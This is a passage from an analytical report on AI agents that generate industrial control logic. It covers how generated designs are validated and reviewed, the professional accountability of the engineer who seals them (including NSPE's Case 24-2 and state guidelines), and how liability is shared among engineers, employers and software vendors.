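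*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, arguing that agents should take over code inspection from people. It concedes that a model may miss the errors in code written by a model from its own family, and recommends using several different models. That may not help if none of them has information about the plant. In tests for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook programming errors every time. Its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% on errors that only someone familiar with the field's conventions would recognise. In one of these, an aircraft maintenance program waited until both flight hours and flight cycles had reached their limits, when either should have been enough. A plant diagram can contain the same kind of error, such as an OR block where there should be an AND block.

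**Simulation and layered validation.** Layered validation runs several different checks on a design so that each can catch what the others miss. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* compares generated code with a reference text, has a language model assess the code's meaning, and then passes it to an expert. The text comparison is quick but crude, since a program with 95 in place of 90 would look almost identical to the reference. The paper leaves tests with real controller hardware for later work.

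*SemaPLC* measures what each layer adds. Its researchers turned the ten ABB narratives into 65 programming tasks and ran the agent's programs beside hidden reference programs. The score, from 0 to 100, shows how closely the outputs agreed. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model:

| Checks during generation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.1 |
| Review against the specification | 30.3 |
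| The same, plus compilation | 43.7 |
| The same, plus tests of the running program | 54.1 |

One program was supposed to use a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed. It compiled, but used 2,500 in both cases. A test of the running program exposed the error, and the agent corrected it.

Even with all the layers, 24.4% of the output checks showed a wrong value. Most came from scenarios where an input had gone past its limit, which is when interlocks matter. The score also excludes alarm outputs, so it provides little information about the 500 settings. The agent wrote its own test scenarios from the requirement, so if it misread the requirement, the tests could repeat the mistake. An engineer who writes a few of the scenarios independently would help more than one who only reads the test report.

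An agent could highlight the parts of a design where its confidence is lowest. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), which tested highlighting in AI-written code, cites earlier work on handwriting recognition in which highlighting errors slowed users down and reduced their error rate. But highlighting can't show that a block is missing, and it may draw attention away from the parts that aren't highlighted. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who started from an AI's review mostly kept to the lines it mentioned. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who started without a review.

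Kersting and Benndorf's assistant for the disc-sorting machine starts by giving advice, and it writes, compiles and deploys code only when the engineer starts each of those steps. It changes nothing while it is advising. For example, when asked about blue discs, it replied that the machine had only chrome, red and black ones.

The ladder prevents a program from reaching the machine without someone's consent, but it doesn't help the engineer judge whether the program is right. In the published example, the engineer deploys the program straight after it compiles. Compilation shows only that the code is valid, and a success message may reassure people more than it should. One participant in the Python experiment ran the supplied tests and checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." A simulation step between compiling and deploying would make the ladder more useful.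 Kersting and Benndorf plan a quantitative evaluation, and say that assessing whether code works will require hardware tests or expert review.

A company could also plant known errors in generated diagrams to measure how many its reviewers catch, and this might improve their reviewing. Participants in the Python experiment fixed 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen their results, although practice may explain part of the gain. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, a figure based on six people. If engineers show the same pattern, long runs of correct work would make them miss more errors, and at ABB's error rate a reviewer sees about 34 correct alarm settings for every wrong one. Planted errors would break up those runs, but someone would have to keep a list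 of them and remove every one before commissioning.

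## The view that the engineer who signs is accountable

Licensing boards hold the engineer who signs a design responsible for all of it, including any mistakes an agent made, even though skilled reviewers can know that a design contains errors and still miss them. In North America, engineers sign by applying a seal, a stamp with their name and licence number. They may seal a design only if they were in responsible charge of it, meaning that they directed and controlled the work.

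Some licensing boards and professional bodies see no need to change the signing engineer's accountability because of AI. Kinney, the executive director of the Texas board, declined a request for a new policy because existing law and rules already covered AI software. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) holds that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement.

### Why one person should answer

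Many people contribute to a generated design. The fertiliser reactor's diagram involved the contractor who wrote the control narrative, the developers of the language model, the vendor who supplied the block library and the prompts, and the engineer who reviewed the result. If the tank overflows, each can blame another. Responsible charge establishes in advance that the engineer who signs the design is accountable.

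This view also holds accountable someone who has control over the design. Licensed engineers have passed exams and gained experience under supervision, and they may work only in fields they know. They can refuse to sign. In North Carolina, a rule in force since May 2024 requires them to have the authority to change or reject the work, both during the project and at the end. According to Eben's *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*, they must also know the project's scope and limits, be able to answer detailed questions about the engineering decisions, and accept full responsibility. They must show that they have accepted this responsibility by keeping calculations, drawings and other records.

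Finally, unlike a language model, the engineer has a licence and a career to lose. California's board can publicly reprove an engineer, suspend the licence for up to two years or revoke it, under the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack. An insurer can pay damages on the engineer's behalf but can't restore the licence.

If the engineer who signs is accountable, nobody has to work out why the model made a mistake. In the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, engineers facing discipline cannot use the software as a defence. The disciplinary board only has to judge whether the engineer did what a careful engineer should have done, and it has the expertise for that.

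The threat of losing a licence gives engineers a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't make them better at finding them. Agents may also increase the amount of work each engineer signs for. ABB estimates that eight hours of engineering labour would cover about ten sections of a narrative with Spec2Control, compared with about three by hand. If companies employ fewer engineers as a result, each one will answer for more interlocks. Engineers who don't have time to check a design for problems can make little use of their right to refuse it.

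### An engineer, a report and a set of plans

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American membership organisation, has applied this view to AI most fully. Its Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on cases with anonymous parties. Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer with strong technical skills but less confidence in writing.

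Client W hired Engineer A to write a report on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data, and to prepare plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A had been observing the site for more than a year. Engineer A had always relied on a mentor, Engineer B, to review drafts, but Engineer B had just retired. Engineer A therefore used AI software to draft both the report and the plans, entering the client's information into it. The software was new to the market, and Engineer A had never used it.

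Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web to make sure the text didn't copy anyone else's. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. Engineer A sealed the report, marked it as a draft and did not mention the AI in either document.

Client W thought the report read as if two people had written it but was otherwise satisfactory. The plans were worse, with some dimensions misaligned and key safety features required by local regulations missing. The client, not Engineer A, noticed these problems and told the engineer to revise the plans.

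The ethics board drew on two earlier opinions about computers. In Case 90-6, about 35 years earlier, it had decided that engineers could seal drawings made with computer-aided design software if they had prepared the drawings themselves or had directed and controlled the people who did. Case 98-3 concerned a CD-ROM for designing construction projects, advertised with the line "never designed a highway before? No problem." An engineer with no experience in the field bought it and began offering design services. The board found this unethical because technology must not replace engineering judgement. It considered Engineer A competent, unlike the CD-ROM buyer, but found that Engineer A had not properly overseen the AI's work.

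The board compared using AI with supervising an engineering intern. Engineer A had checked the report much as a supervisor would check an intern's draft, so it remained under the engineer's direction and control. For a design, the supervisor should set guidelines and constraints at the start, challenge what the intern or the program recommends, and understand the result before accepting it. Engineer A had not done this with the plans. The board reached three conclusions:

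1. The use of AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text, but had not obtained permission to share the client's private information and had left out required technical citations.
2. Using AI to draft the plans was not unethical in itself. Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the work and giving it to the client.
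3. Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. Engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

The intern comparison is useful because engineers already know how to supervise beginners, but it is incomplete. An intern who forgets the reactor's lower limit can explain their thinking, which helps the supervisor decide where else to look for mistakes. An agent's explanation is less reliable for this purpose. A supervisor also learns an intern's habits over several months, while a software update can change how an agent behaves overnight.

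### Whether to tell the client

The board's third conclusion doesn't fit well with the reasoning before it. In the discussion, the board cites Case 83-3, which requires engineers to acknowledge significant contributions by others. The board also finds that AI "fundamentally shaped the report and design documents, warranting disclosure" under the ethics code's mandatory rule on giving credit. But in the conclusion, it likens AI to other design software and finds no duty to disclose.

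The board seems to treat AI as an intern when it discusses supervision and credit, but as a drafting program when it decides about disclosure. Either comparison could be right, but they lead to different duties. Engineers don't have to credit a drafting program, but they would mislead the client if they presented an intern's design as entirely their own.

Control engineers have practical reasons to tell the client that they used an agent. A client who knows that an agent built the interlocks can ask for additional tests, such as starting with an empty tank. The engineer may also need the client's consent to use the agent, because control narratives and piping drawings often contain confidential information. The ethics board likened entering Client W's data into an "open-source" AI interface to making it public. But privacy depends on where the software runs and who can read the data, not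 on whether the code is open. An open-weight model on a company's own server, like the one in Fares and Herbold's study, can keep the data private.

### What licensing bodies require

State boards, not NSPE, have the power to take away an engineer's licence. Together they form the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes licensing exams and model laws. NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) reports that the council adopted a position statement on AI at its annual meeting in August 2025 and called on its member boards to write their own rules or guidelines.

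The position statement doesn't bind engineers unless their state adopts it. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent its licensees the text with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). The board called the statement prudent guidance but said that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors had already approved more detailed advice, *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, in July 2025. Professional Engineers and Geoscientists Newfoundland and Labrador (PEGNL), which licenses engineers in that province, followed in May 2026 with *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work*.

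| | NCEES Position Statement 6.10 | North Carolina | Newfoundland and Labrador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Engineers must not use AI to work outside their field | The same, and they must be able to reproduce the output without AI | Engineers must know the tool well enough to judge its accuracy and limits |
| Checks | Independent checks before anyone uses the result | Review of work in progress and of the final product | Independent verification, with closer review of language models |
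| Records | Methods, data sources and assumptions | Inputs, outputs, processing methods, assessments of the tool and validation | Tool and version, what it did, sources and validation |
| Telling the client | No express duty | No express duty | Required where AI materially influences the work |
| Force | Advisory unless a state adopts it | Guidelines for applying a binding rule | Breaches could lead to discipline |

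PEGNL's guideline, which explicitly covers monitoring and control systems, is the most relevant to control engineering. It sets higher expectations where safety is at stake. Engineers must test a tool on problems with known answers and look for conditions in which it fails. A company could do this by giving an agent the narratives of plants it has already commissioned and comparing the agent's diagrams with the originals. PEGNL expects more human review because nobody can fully inspect how a language model reaches its answer. Firms also have duties, including approving and auditing tools and training staff.

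Engineers may verify an AI's output "using traditional methods or professional judgment", and the second option weakens the requirement for independent checks. Reading the diagram and finding it reasonable could pass as professional judgement, but it is much less likely to reveal that something is missing than a traditional method such as recalculating the reactor's alarm settings from the narrative.

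North Carolina's most demanding requirement is that engineers be able to reproduce the output without AI. Several diagrams can implement the same narrative correctly, so an engineer who could build a working version by hand, or tune the loop with a conventional tool, should presumably qualify even if the result weren't identical. Someone who had only ever corrected generated diagrams might not qualify. The requirement makes deskilling a licensing problem as well as a training problem, because engineers who can no longer design an interlock themselves are not allowed to seal one. The guidelines don't provide for testing this ability, so a board would probably look into it only after a complaint.

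The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE), a British professional body, also published a position statement in November 2026 (Traviss, 2026, *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*). CIBSE says it sets out principles for adopting AI while reinforcing professional accountability, human judgement and building safety. Like NCEES's position statement, it is not a licensing rule.

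Professional bodies can go further. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has required its members and regulated firms to comply with a standard on AI since 9 March 2026 (Ward, 2026). By contrast, the American Council of Engineering Companies publishes its *Guidelines on the Use of AI by Design Professional Firms* with a notice that they create no requirements and are not part of the standard of care, the level of care that the law expects of a professional.

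### How much involvement is enough

Everyone agrees that the signing engineer must check the work, but it is harder to say whether an engineer who only checks it may sign. In Case 24-2, the ethics board quotes a definition from NSPE's *Responsible Charge* (2017) that requires the engineer to take an active part "from conception to completion". Reviewing documents after they are prepared, without involvement in the design and development, does not meet this definition. NSPE last revised this position in 2019 and gave it an expiry date of September 2022, but the board still relied on it.

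Taken literally, the definition rules out having the agent design and the engineer check, which is the arrangement many supporters of AI agents have in mind. Raybon, the executive director of Florida's licensing board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm has produced. Architects have a similar rule, called responsible control. Their licensing boards' national council plans to reassess whether it suits AI tools, according to Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*.

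The ethics board did not apply the definition strictly. Engineer A gathered the information for both documents and reviewed them after the AI had drafted them. For the report, Engineer A also refined the prompts, but the board mostly credited the thorough review afterwards. It seems that a good enough review can count as direction and control for a written report, while a design needs guidance from the start.

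State laws vary on when engineers may seal plans that others prepared. Utah's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets engineers seal some plans prepared by people who are exempt from licensing, if the engineers review the plans thoroughly and make any necessary corrections. The provision concerns building permits and clients who want a building or structure designed, so it may not apply to a reactor's control logic. It also refers to a "person", which an agent is not. An engineer might argue instead that a plan made with an agent is their own work, like one made with drafting software, but that argument becomes less convincing as the agent makes more of the decisions.

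NSPE's definition does offer a way forward, because it focuses on who makes the engineering decisions. The signing engineer must make them personally or supervise the people who do. Nobody has to wire every block to meet that standard. For the reactor, an engineer in responsible charge should at least have decided:

- at which levels the acid must stop, and why
- what the acid valve does if the level transmitter fails
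- how operators refill the tank after a shutdown
- whether someone who changes an alarm setting may also change the interlock that depends on it

The finished diagram contains an answer to each of these questions, even if nobody asked them. If the agent connects the interlock to the alarms because the library makes that easy, the last question has been settled. An engineer who notices the connection and accepts it for a good reason has made a decision, but if the engineer approves the diagram without noticing it, nobody has made one.

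The engineer should settle these points before the agent starts, then compare the result with them. That would fit North Carolina's rule, which requires examination and direction "throughout the development of the work". The board wrote the rule for people, and in 2024 extended it from employees to subcontractors and others outside the firm. A subcontractor's drawings take weeks, so a supervisor has time to look at them in progress. But an agent may try and reject several versions in a few minutes, and finish before the engineer can look at the work and direct it.

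Companies could make the agent pause at important decisions. Spec2Control can already do this when the choice of control strategy is unclear. The pauses in Kersting and Benndorf's assistant control what the program may do next but don't settle its engineering choices. At a useful pause, the agent would present the engineering choice itself, such as whether the acid valve should close when the transmitter fails.

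The extra time seems acceptable. If an engineer spent ten minutes per section on such decisions, Spec2Control would still save 55–66% of the time the work takes by hand, down from 63–72%, by ABB's estimates. The larger risk is that engineers will click through the questions without reading them, as people do with cookie notices.

### Engineers who need no licence

Many American control engineers have no licence and don't need one. State laws generally require a licence for engineering services offered to the public, but most states have an industrial exemption for engineers who work on their employer's own products or plant. Its wording varies by state, and some states extend it to public utilities.

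An engineer at a fertiliser company can therefore usually design the interlock for the company's own reactor without a licence, while an independent consultant would usually need one for the same job. Engineers at automation vendors may or may not need a licence, depending on the state and on what their employer sells. NCEES offers a licensing exam in control systems, but much of the work in the field doesn't require a licence.

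Mistakes in exempt work can harm a company's neighbours, which weakens the usual argument for the exemption, that the company controls the work and bears the losses if it goes wrong. In September 2018, gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley, in Massachusetts, killed one person after a utility's contractors replaced an old main. The lines that measured the gas pressure were still attached to the old pipe. As the pressure there fell, the regulators opened to compensate and sent far too much gas into the pipes still in use. The utility's plans had not included moving the measuring lines, and state law did not require a licensed engineer to seal the plans. Federal investigators recommended that the state end the exemption for utilities, and Massachusetts soon required a licensed engineer's approval for much gas work. A licensed engineer might also have missed the omission, but would have had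 a personal duty to look for it.

Where the exemption applies, the employer's controls replace the seal. Company procedures determine who may approve a design, and customers run acceptance tests. Safety law also puts duties on the company. For example, the federal process safety rule requires plants with large amounts of certain hazardous chemicals to analyse the hazards, review changes before making them, and do a safety review before starting up new equipment. Safety standards add requirements for competence and independent assessment. Some engineers hold voluntary certificates, such as the one ISA offers to automation professionals, but losing a certificate doesn't stop anyone from working.

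These controls may be stricter than a licensing board's requirements, and often are in large chemical companies. But they don't necessarily identify one person who can refuse the design. An unlicensed engineer who approves a bad interlock may lose their job or have to answer for it in court, but no board can stop them from designing interlocks somewhere else. They also have less protection when they refuse to approve one, because they can't tell a manager that signing would be illegal, as a licensed engineer can.

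A company can reproduce part of the arrangement by naming one engineer for each generated design, giving that person the right to stop its release, and protecting them when they use that right. NSPE would prefer to extend licensing. It holds that a professional engineer in responsible charge should carry out engineering work, and argues in a separate statement that people who develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards. Elizabeth Beckett, the president of NCEES, is more cautious. In its *Licensure Exchange* (2026), she suggests asking where emerging fields put the public at risk and whether the current system deals with that risk, but adds that this does not mean licensing everything.

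### No disciplinary case yet

No licensing board seems to have published a disciplinary case over an AI-generated engineering design. Case 24-2 is an ethics opinion and carries no penalty. The technology is new, and complaints take time. Another possible reason is that where engineers don't have to tell clients about AI, a client who finds a missing safety feature may never learn that an agent left it out.

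Boards are preparing for such complaints. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, argues in the same issue of NCEES's newsletter that investigators who ask whether an engineer used AI should also ask whether it was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and with enough oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the result. Cornett expects guidance to differ between states for some time, and advises boards and firms to gain experience with AI on administrative tasks before using it on anything that needs a seal.

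PEGNL has gone further and listed the evidence that its complaints committee will consider. For a design made with a commercial language model, this includes why the engineer trusted the vendor, how they verified the output, what oversight they provided and how openly they reported the use of AI. An engineer who sealed the reactor's diagram would need more than the diagram and a signature to answer those questions. The most useful evidence might be a dated note, written before the agent started, stating what the acid valve should do when the level transmitter fails.

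## The view that toolmakers and employers should share accountability

An engineer who signs an AI-generated design also answers for choices that other people made. The software vendor picked the language model and wrote its instructions, and the employer usually bought the software and set the deadline. Supporters of shared accountability argue that vendors and employers should answer for the parts they control, while the engineer still answers for the review.

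### What the signer doesn't control

A vendor may know about weaknesses that a reviewer can't discover. ABB's researchers, for instance, knew that their model had improvised or omitted permissions that apply only between two limits, like the one for the fertiliser reactor's acid. An engineer who knew about this weakness would check every such permission, but neither the finished diagram nor an inspection of the language model would reveal it.

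The employer controls how much time engineers have for review. Suppose a manager sees how quickly the diagrams appear and schedules 20 sections a day, twice what ABB's estimates allow. The engineer then has 24 minutes for each section. Corrections take five, which leaves 19 minutes for a review that should take about 43. The engineer can refuse to sign, but would have to do so every day.

Holding only the signer accountable may also leave in place errors that the vendor could easily prevent. At the error rate in ABB's test, 100 plants with 500 alarm settings each would start with about 1,450 wrong settings. A vendor can prevent some of these in all 100 plants at once by improving its prompts, while 100 reviewers have to find them one by one. A vendor that never pays for such errors has less reason to improve its prompts, although the risk of losing customers may still give it some.

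### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, and accepts responsibility for the result by starting it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

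One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer's learning program was sound, and the manufacturer could not have foreseen this decision.

The responsibility gap is narrower in control design because the diagram doesn't keep learning after the agent draws it. Matthias contrasts neural networks, whose knowledge nobody can read directly, with systems of explicit rules that people can inspect and correct. A function block diagram consists of explicit rules even when a neural network wrote it, so an engineer who couldn't predict what the agent would draw can still read the diagram before it is used in the plant. Matthias's argument applies better to the systems that Du and Chan survey, in which a model keeps adjusting targets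 while the plant is running.

In a footnote, Matthias considers having an expert verify each result and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the cancer detector he was discussing was meant for places without experts. If every machine could have an expert, he argues, "nobody would need the machine in the first place." ABB's estimates suggest otherwise, since Spec2Control would save well over half of the labour even with an engineer reviewing every section. A harder problem is that careful reviewers still miss errors. When an agent makes a mistake that its vendor could not have predicted and a competent reviewer would not have found, something like Matthias's gap remains.

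### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that one person takes blame that belongs to several. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. But a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology, at the expense of the human who happens to be closest to it.

Elish's first case comes from process control. In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core, so operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

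Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission described problems throughout the organisation, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes. But the designers had left out the reading the operators needed, and managers had run the plant for weeks with a pipe that kept clogging. The managers had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

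A signing engineer has more control than those operators did. The engineer doesn't have to approve an interlock within minutes while alarms are sounding, and can run another simulation or ask the customer a question. The comparison fits best when the employer has taken away the time for such checks, as with the 19-minute reviews, or when the vendor has not disclosed a known weakness. In those cases, a licensing board that looked only at the missed limit would learn little about why the engineer missed it.

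### Choosing to rely on a tool

Defenders of the signer's accountability can reply that relying on an agent is a choice. An engineer who knows that an agent's output is unpredictable knows enough to decide whether to use it and how much to check it. English legal opinion tends to support this view. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, the UKJT's draft statement on AI treats the technology in many cases as a tool of the people who control it, such as a radiologist who uses AI to read scans.

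This is a good answer to Matthias where the engineer had a real choice. It is weaker where the employer requires the tool, or where clients who pay by the hour expect engineers to use everything that saves time. It also doesn't show that only the signer should be accountable. One party's accountability doesn't reduce another's, so an engineer can owe a full explanation of the review while the vendor owes a full explanation of what its tests had shown. The financial loss does have to be divided, since every dollar the vendor pays towards it is one that somebody else doesn't have to pay.

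### Licences for people who build AI

One way to hold toolmakers accountable is to license them. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes that only licensed engineers may build commercial AI products. They would have to train, prove their competence and meet technical and ethical standards for each field of use. Basic mistakes in a system that lives depend on would be malpractice, and an engineer who made them could lose the right to practise. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of medical AI tools that developers built in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Reviews found elementary errors in how the developers had trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for use on patients, although hospitals were already using some.

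Sharma wants to give individual engineers the standing to resist an employer who puts profit first, which is also the main argument for an engineer's right to refuse to seal a design. Sharma's proposal would work best for people who adapt a model to one field, such as the ABB researchers who wrote the prompts for each block library. It is harder to say which engineer should lose a licence when a general-purpose model sets an alarm at 95% instead of 90%, because thousands of people may have contributed to that model and none of them decided anything about alarms.

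NSPE wants licensing standards for AI with a direct impact on public safety. Its first version of this position, adopted in September 2023, covered people who design, develop or oversee such systems (NSPE, 2023). The current statement on NSPE's website adds people who deploy them, which could include the engineering manager who introduces an agent at a plant. The statement also says upgrades should meet the same standard of care as the first release. In separate advice to the American standards institute NIST, NSPE asked for a licensed or certified person with authority to approve or reject an AI project.

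It is unclear whether any of this covers a design agent. A vendor could argue that its agent has no direct impact on safety, because an engineer checks everything before it reaches a plant. A new licence for AI developers would also reach few of them unless lawmakers narrowed the industrial exemption, under which people who work on their employer's own products need no licence.

### What employers could owe

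Employers can act sooner, because they already control the schedule, the training and the choice of tool. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) comes from the research arm of the American engineering firms' association and draws on 21 interviews with firms, clients, insurers, lawyers, licensing officials and technology suppliers. It advises firms to:

- test AI tools before using them widely, and monitor them as the models change
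- state which activities need review by a licensed engineer
- keep schedule pressure from compromising engineering judgement
- train staff to recognise the tools' limits, and give younger engineers supervised technical work

Accountability is also connected to skills. One public infrastructure owner told the ACEC Research Institute that the greatest long-term risk was professionals losing the expertise to notice when AI is wrong. If an employer never lets junior engineers build an interlock and later makes them reviewers, it has helped cause any failure to catch errors.

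Firms face no penalty for ignoring these recommendations. The institute also says that the licensed engineer remains responsible however the firm uses AI. ASCE (2025) reported a survey in which more than a third of firms had limited or no project controls for the risks of using AI in design and construction.

A stricter duty would have to be measurable. A firm could set a minimum review time for each type of section, based on how long its own careful reviews take, and require a manager to sign any reduction. This wouldn't guarantee that the engineer uses the time well, but it would record which manager approved the 19 minutes.

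### Who pays if the reactor overflows

Courts already divide losses among several parties, mostly without special rules for AI. Suppose a wrong alarm setting lets the reactor overflow, and acid injures a neighbour and damages the plant. Several claims are possible:

| Who claims | From whom | Ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | Plant owner or engineering firm | Negligence | Proving that someone was careless |
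| Neighbour | Software vendor | Product liability, where it covers software | Proving that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury |
| Plant owner | Engineering firm | Contract or professional negligence | Showing that a competent engineer would have done better |
| Engineering firm | Software vendor | Contract | Disclaimers in the software licence |

In a negligence claim, the injured person generally has to show that the other side owed them a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused the loss. The engineer's employer usually pays. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, which covers the UKJT's final statement of July 2026, explains that an employer can be liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using an AI system, but nobody can be liable on behalf of the system itself, because it isn't a legal person. An employer that schedules 19-minute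 reviews might also be negligent in its own right.

So employers already share liability, even though a licensing board can discipline only the engineer. But if neither the engineer nor the firm was careless, a negligence claim against them should fail, and the neighbour may recover nothing. This is the legal counterpart of Matthias's gap, and English law closes it in some situations by imposing duties that nobody can delegate. For example, a hospital trust can't escape its duty to patients by blaming the developer of a faulty AI tool.

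According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the UKJT concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. But if a company adapts a model for plant logic and sees it omit limits during the company's own tests, it would find it hard to argue that an omitted limit was unforeseeable.

Mishcon de Reya notes that the final statement added material on two doctrines that apply when several people have made mistakes. The first allows that a claimant may succeed by showing that a mistake contributed materially to the damage, even if it was not the only cause. Under the second, contributory negligence, a court reduces the compensation if the claimant was also careless. For example, a plant owner whose operators ignored a rising level for an hour would probably recover less.

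### Reasonable care, with and without AI

According to Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI revolution* (2025), designers in the United States must show the care and competence that peers of good standing ordinarily show, unless a law or contract demands more. Missing an error is therefore not automatically negligent. In the Python experiment, 61% of the planted defects survived review. If competent control engineers missed a similar share, a signer could argue that an ordinary careful reviewer would have missed the defect in dispute. A claimant would reply that careful engineers also test designs, and that they would have raised the simulated level past 90%.

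Stevens & Bolton report that the UKJT's statement lists ways a professional could be negligent when using AI, including choosing an unsuitable model, not looking into it properly beforehand, and not testing it or validating its output. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* mentions another, which is failing to explain to clients how the professional is using AI. NSPE's ethics board, by contrast, found no general duty to tell clients about AI use. The UKJT's statement doesn't bind judges, but they have adopted the taskforce's earlier ones.

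Refusing to use AI could also become negligent. The UKJT accepts this where a competent member of the profession would have used it. The law firm Clark Hill predicts that refusing AI may soon look like refusing drafting software. In product liability, a manufacturer may have to adopt a feasible safety improvement even if its whole industry has ignored it. Clark Hill expects this standard and the one for professionals to move closer together as AI tools become reliable and common. Kassabian and Lim (2024), an engineer and a lawyer, compare the question with self-driving cars. They suggest there is a logic to requiring a technology once it is demonstrably better than most people, even if it still makes mistakes.

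Control logic design seems some way from that point. The robot engineers in Fares and Herbold's study finished far more tasks without an agent than with one, so it would be odd to call them careless for not using one. Better models will change such results, but the comparison with peers also depends on what other engineers do.

The argument is stronger for checking. A program that compares 500 alarm settings with the narrative costs little to run and doesn't get tired, and Kassabian and Lim think AI could outperform people at checking very large amounts of output. The ACEC Research Institute expects that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use an AI-assisted review. An engineer could then be negligent for trusting an agent too much or for not using one. That would weaken the reply to Matthias, which assumes that the engineer was free not to use the tool.

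### Product liability in Europe

Strict product liability applies when a defective product causes harm, even if no one was negligent. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) extends this liability to software, including AI, and leaves claims based on contract or fault to national law. Wolf Theiss' *Software, digital products and AI* calls this the first time that standalone software has come under no-fault liability.

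The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into their own law. Many will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gave this count when less than four months remained:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | 3 (Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands |
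| First steps only | 7, including France and Ireland |
| No known public progress | 5 (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain) |

More states have probably finished since then. In a country that hasn't, an injured person generally can't use the directive against a company until national law implements it. The older rules also apply to an agent that a customer bought in April, though a substantial update can count as a new product.

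The new rules help claimants who have difficulty seeing inside a model. Reed Smith explains that a court may presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. Many countries still allow manufacturers a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but Finland does not.

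In the reactor case, the directive would help the injured neighbour more than the plant owner, because it compensates individuals and excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, such as the tank. The neighbour would still have to link the injury to a defect in the agent. The vendor would probably answer that it sold a drafting tool for engineers to check, and that such a tool can sometimes make mistakes without being defective. This answer would be less convincing if the vendor had advertised that the agent could produce complete projects from a plain-language description. The neighbour may find it easier to claim against the engineering firm, because a company that produces the control program could itself count as the manufacturer of a software product.

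According to Stevens & Bolton, strict liability in England applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. An agent used only during design would presumably not be covered, even if the machine running the program it wrote would be.

### Contracts and insurance

Liability between companies usually depends mostly on their contract. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UKJT expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI. Engineering firms seldom have much bargaining power over software terms. Kassabian and Lim expect technology firms' click-through agreements to disclaim all liability for output and leave the user to verify it.

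Suppose the overflow costs the plant owner $3 million. The engineering firm has limited its liability to $1 million, and its agent's licence limits the vendor's to one year's fees, or $30,000. If the courts enforce both limits and the firm is liable:

| Party | Share of the loss |
|---|---|
| Plant owner | $2,000,000 (67%) |
| Engineering firm | $970,000 (32%) |
| Software vendor | $30,000 (1%) |

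The vendor would pay no more even if its agent had made the original mistake and the vendor had known of the weakness, unless the law set the limit aside for that reason. These limits don't bind the neighbour, who signed neither contract, and the EU directive doesn't let a manufacturer use a contract to exclude its liability to injured people.

Clients have more influence. Some infrastructure owners are starting to put clauses on acceptable AI uses, disclosure, approval and similar matters in their engineering contracts, according to a couple of the ACEC Research Institute's interviewees. A plant owner could use such a clause to require the vendor's list of known weaknesses before anyone uses the AI tool to generate an interlock.

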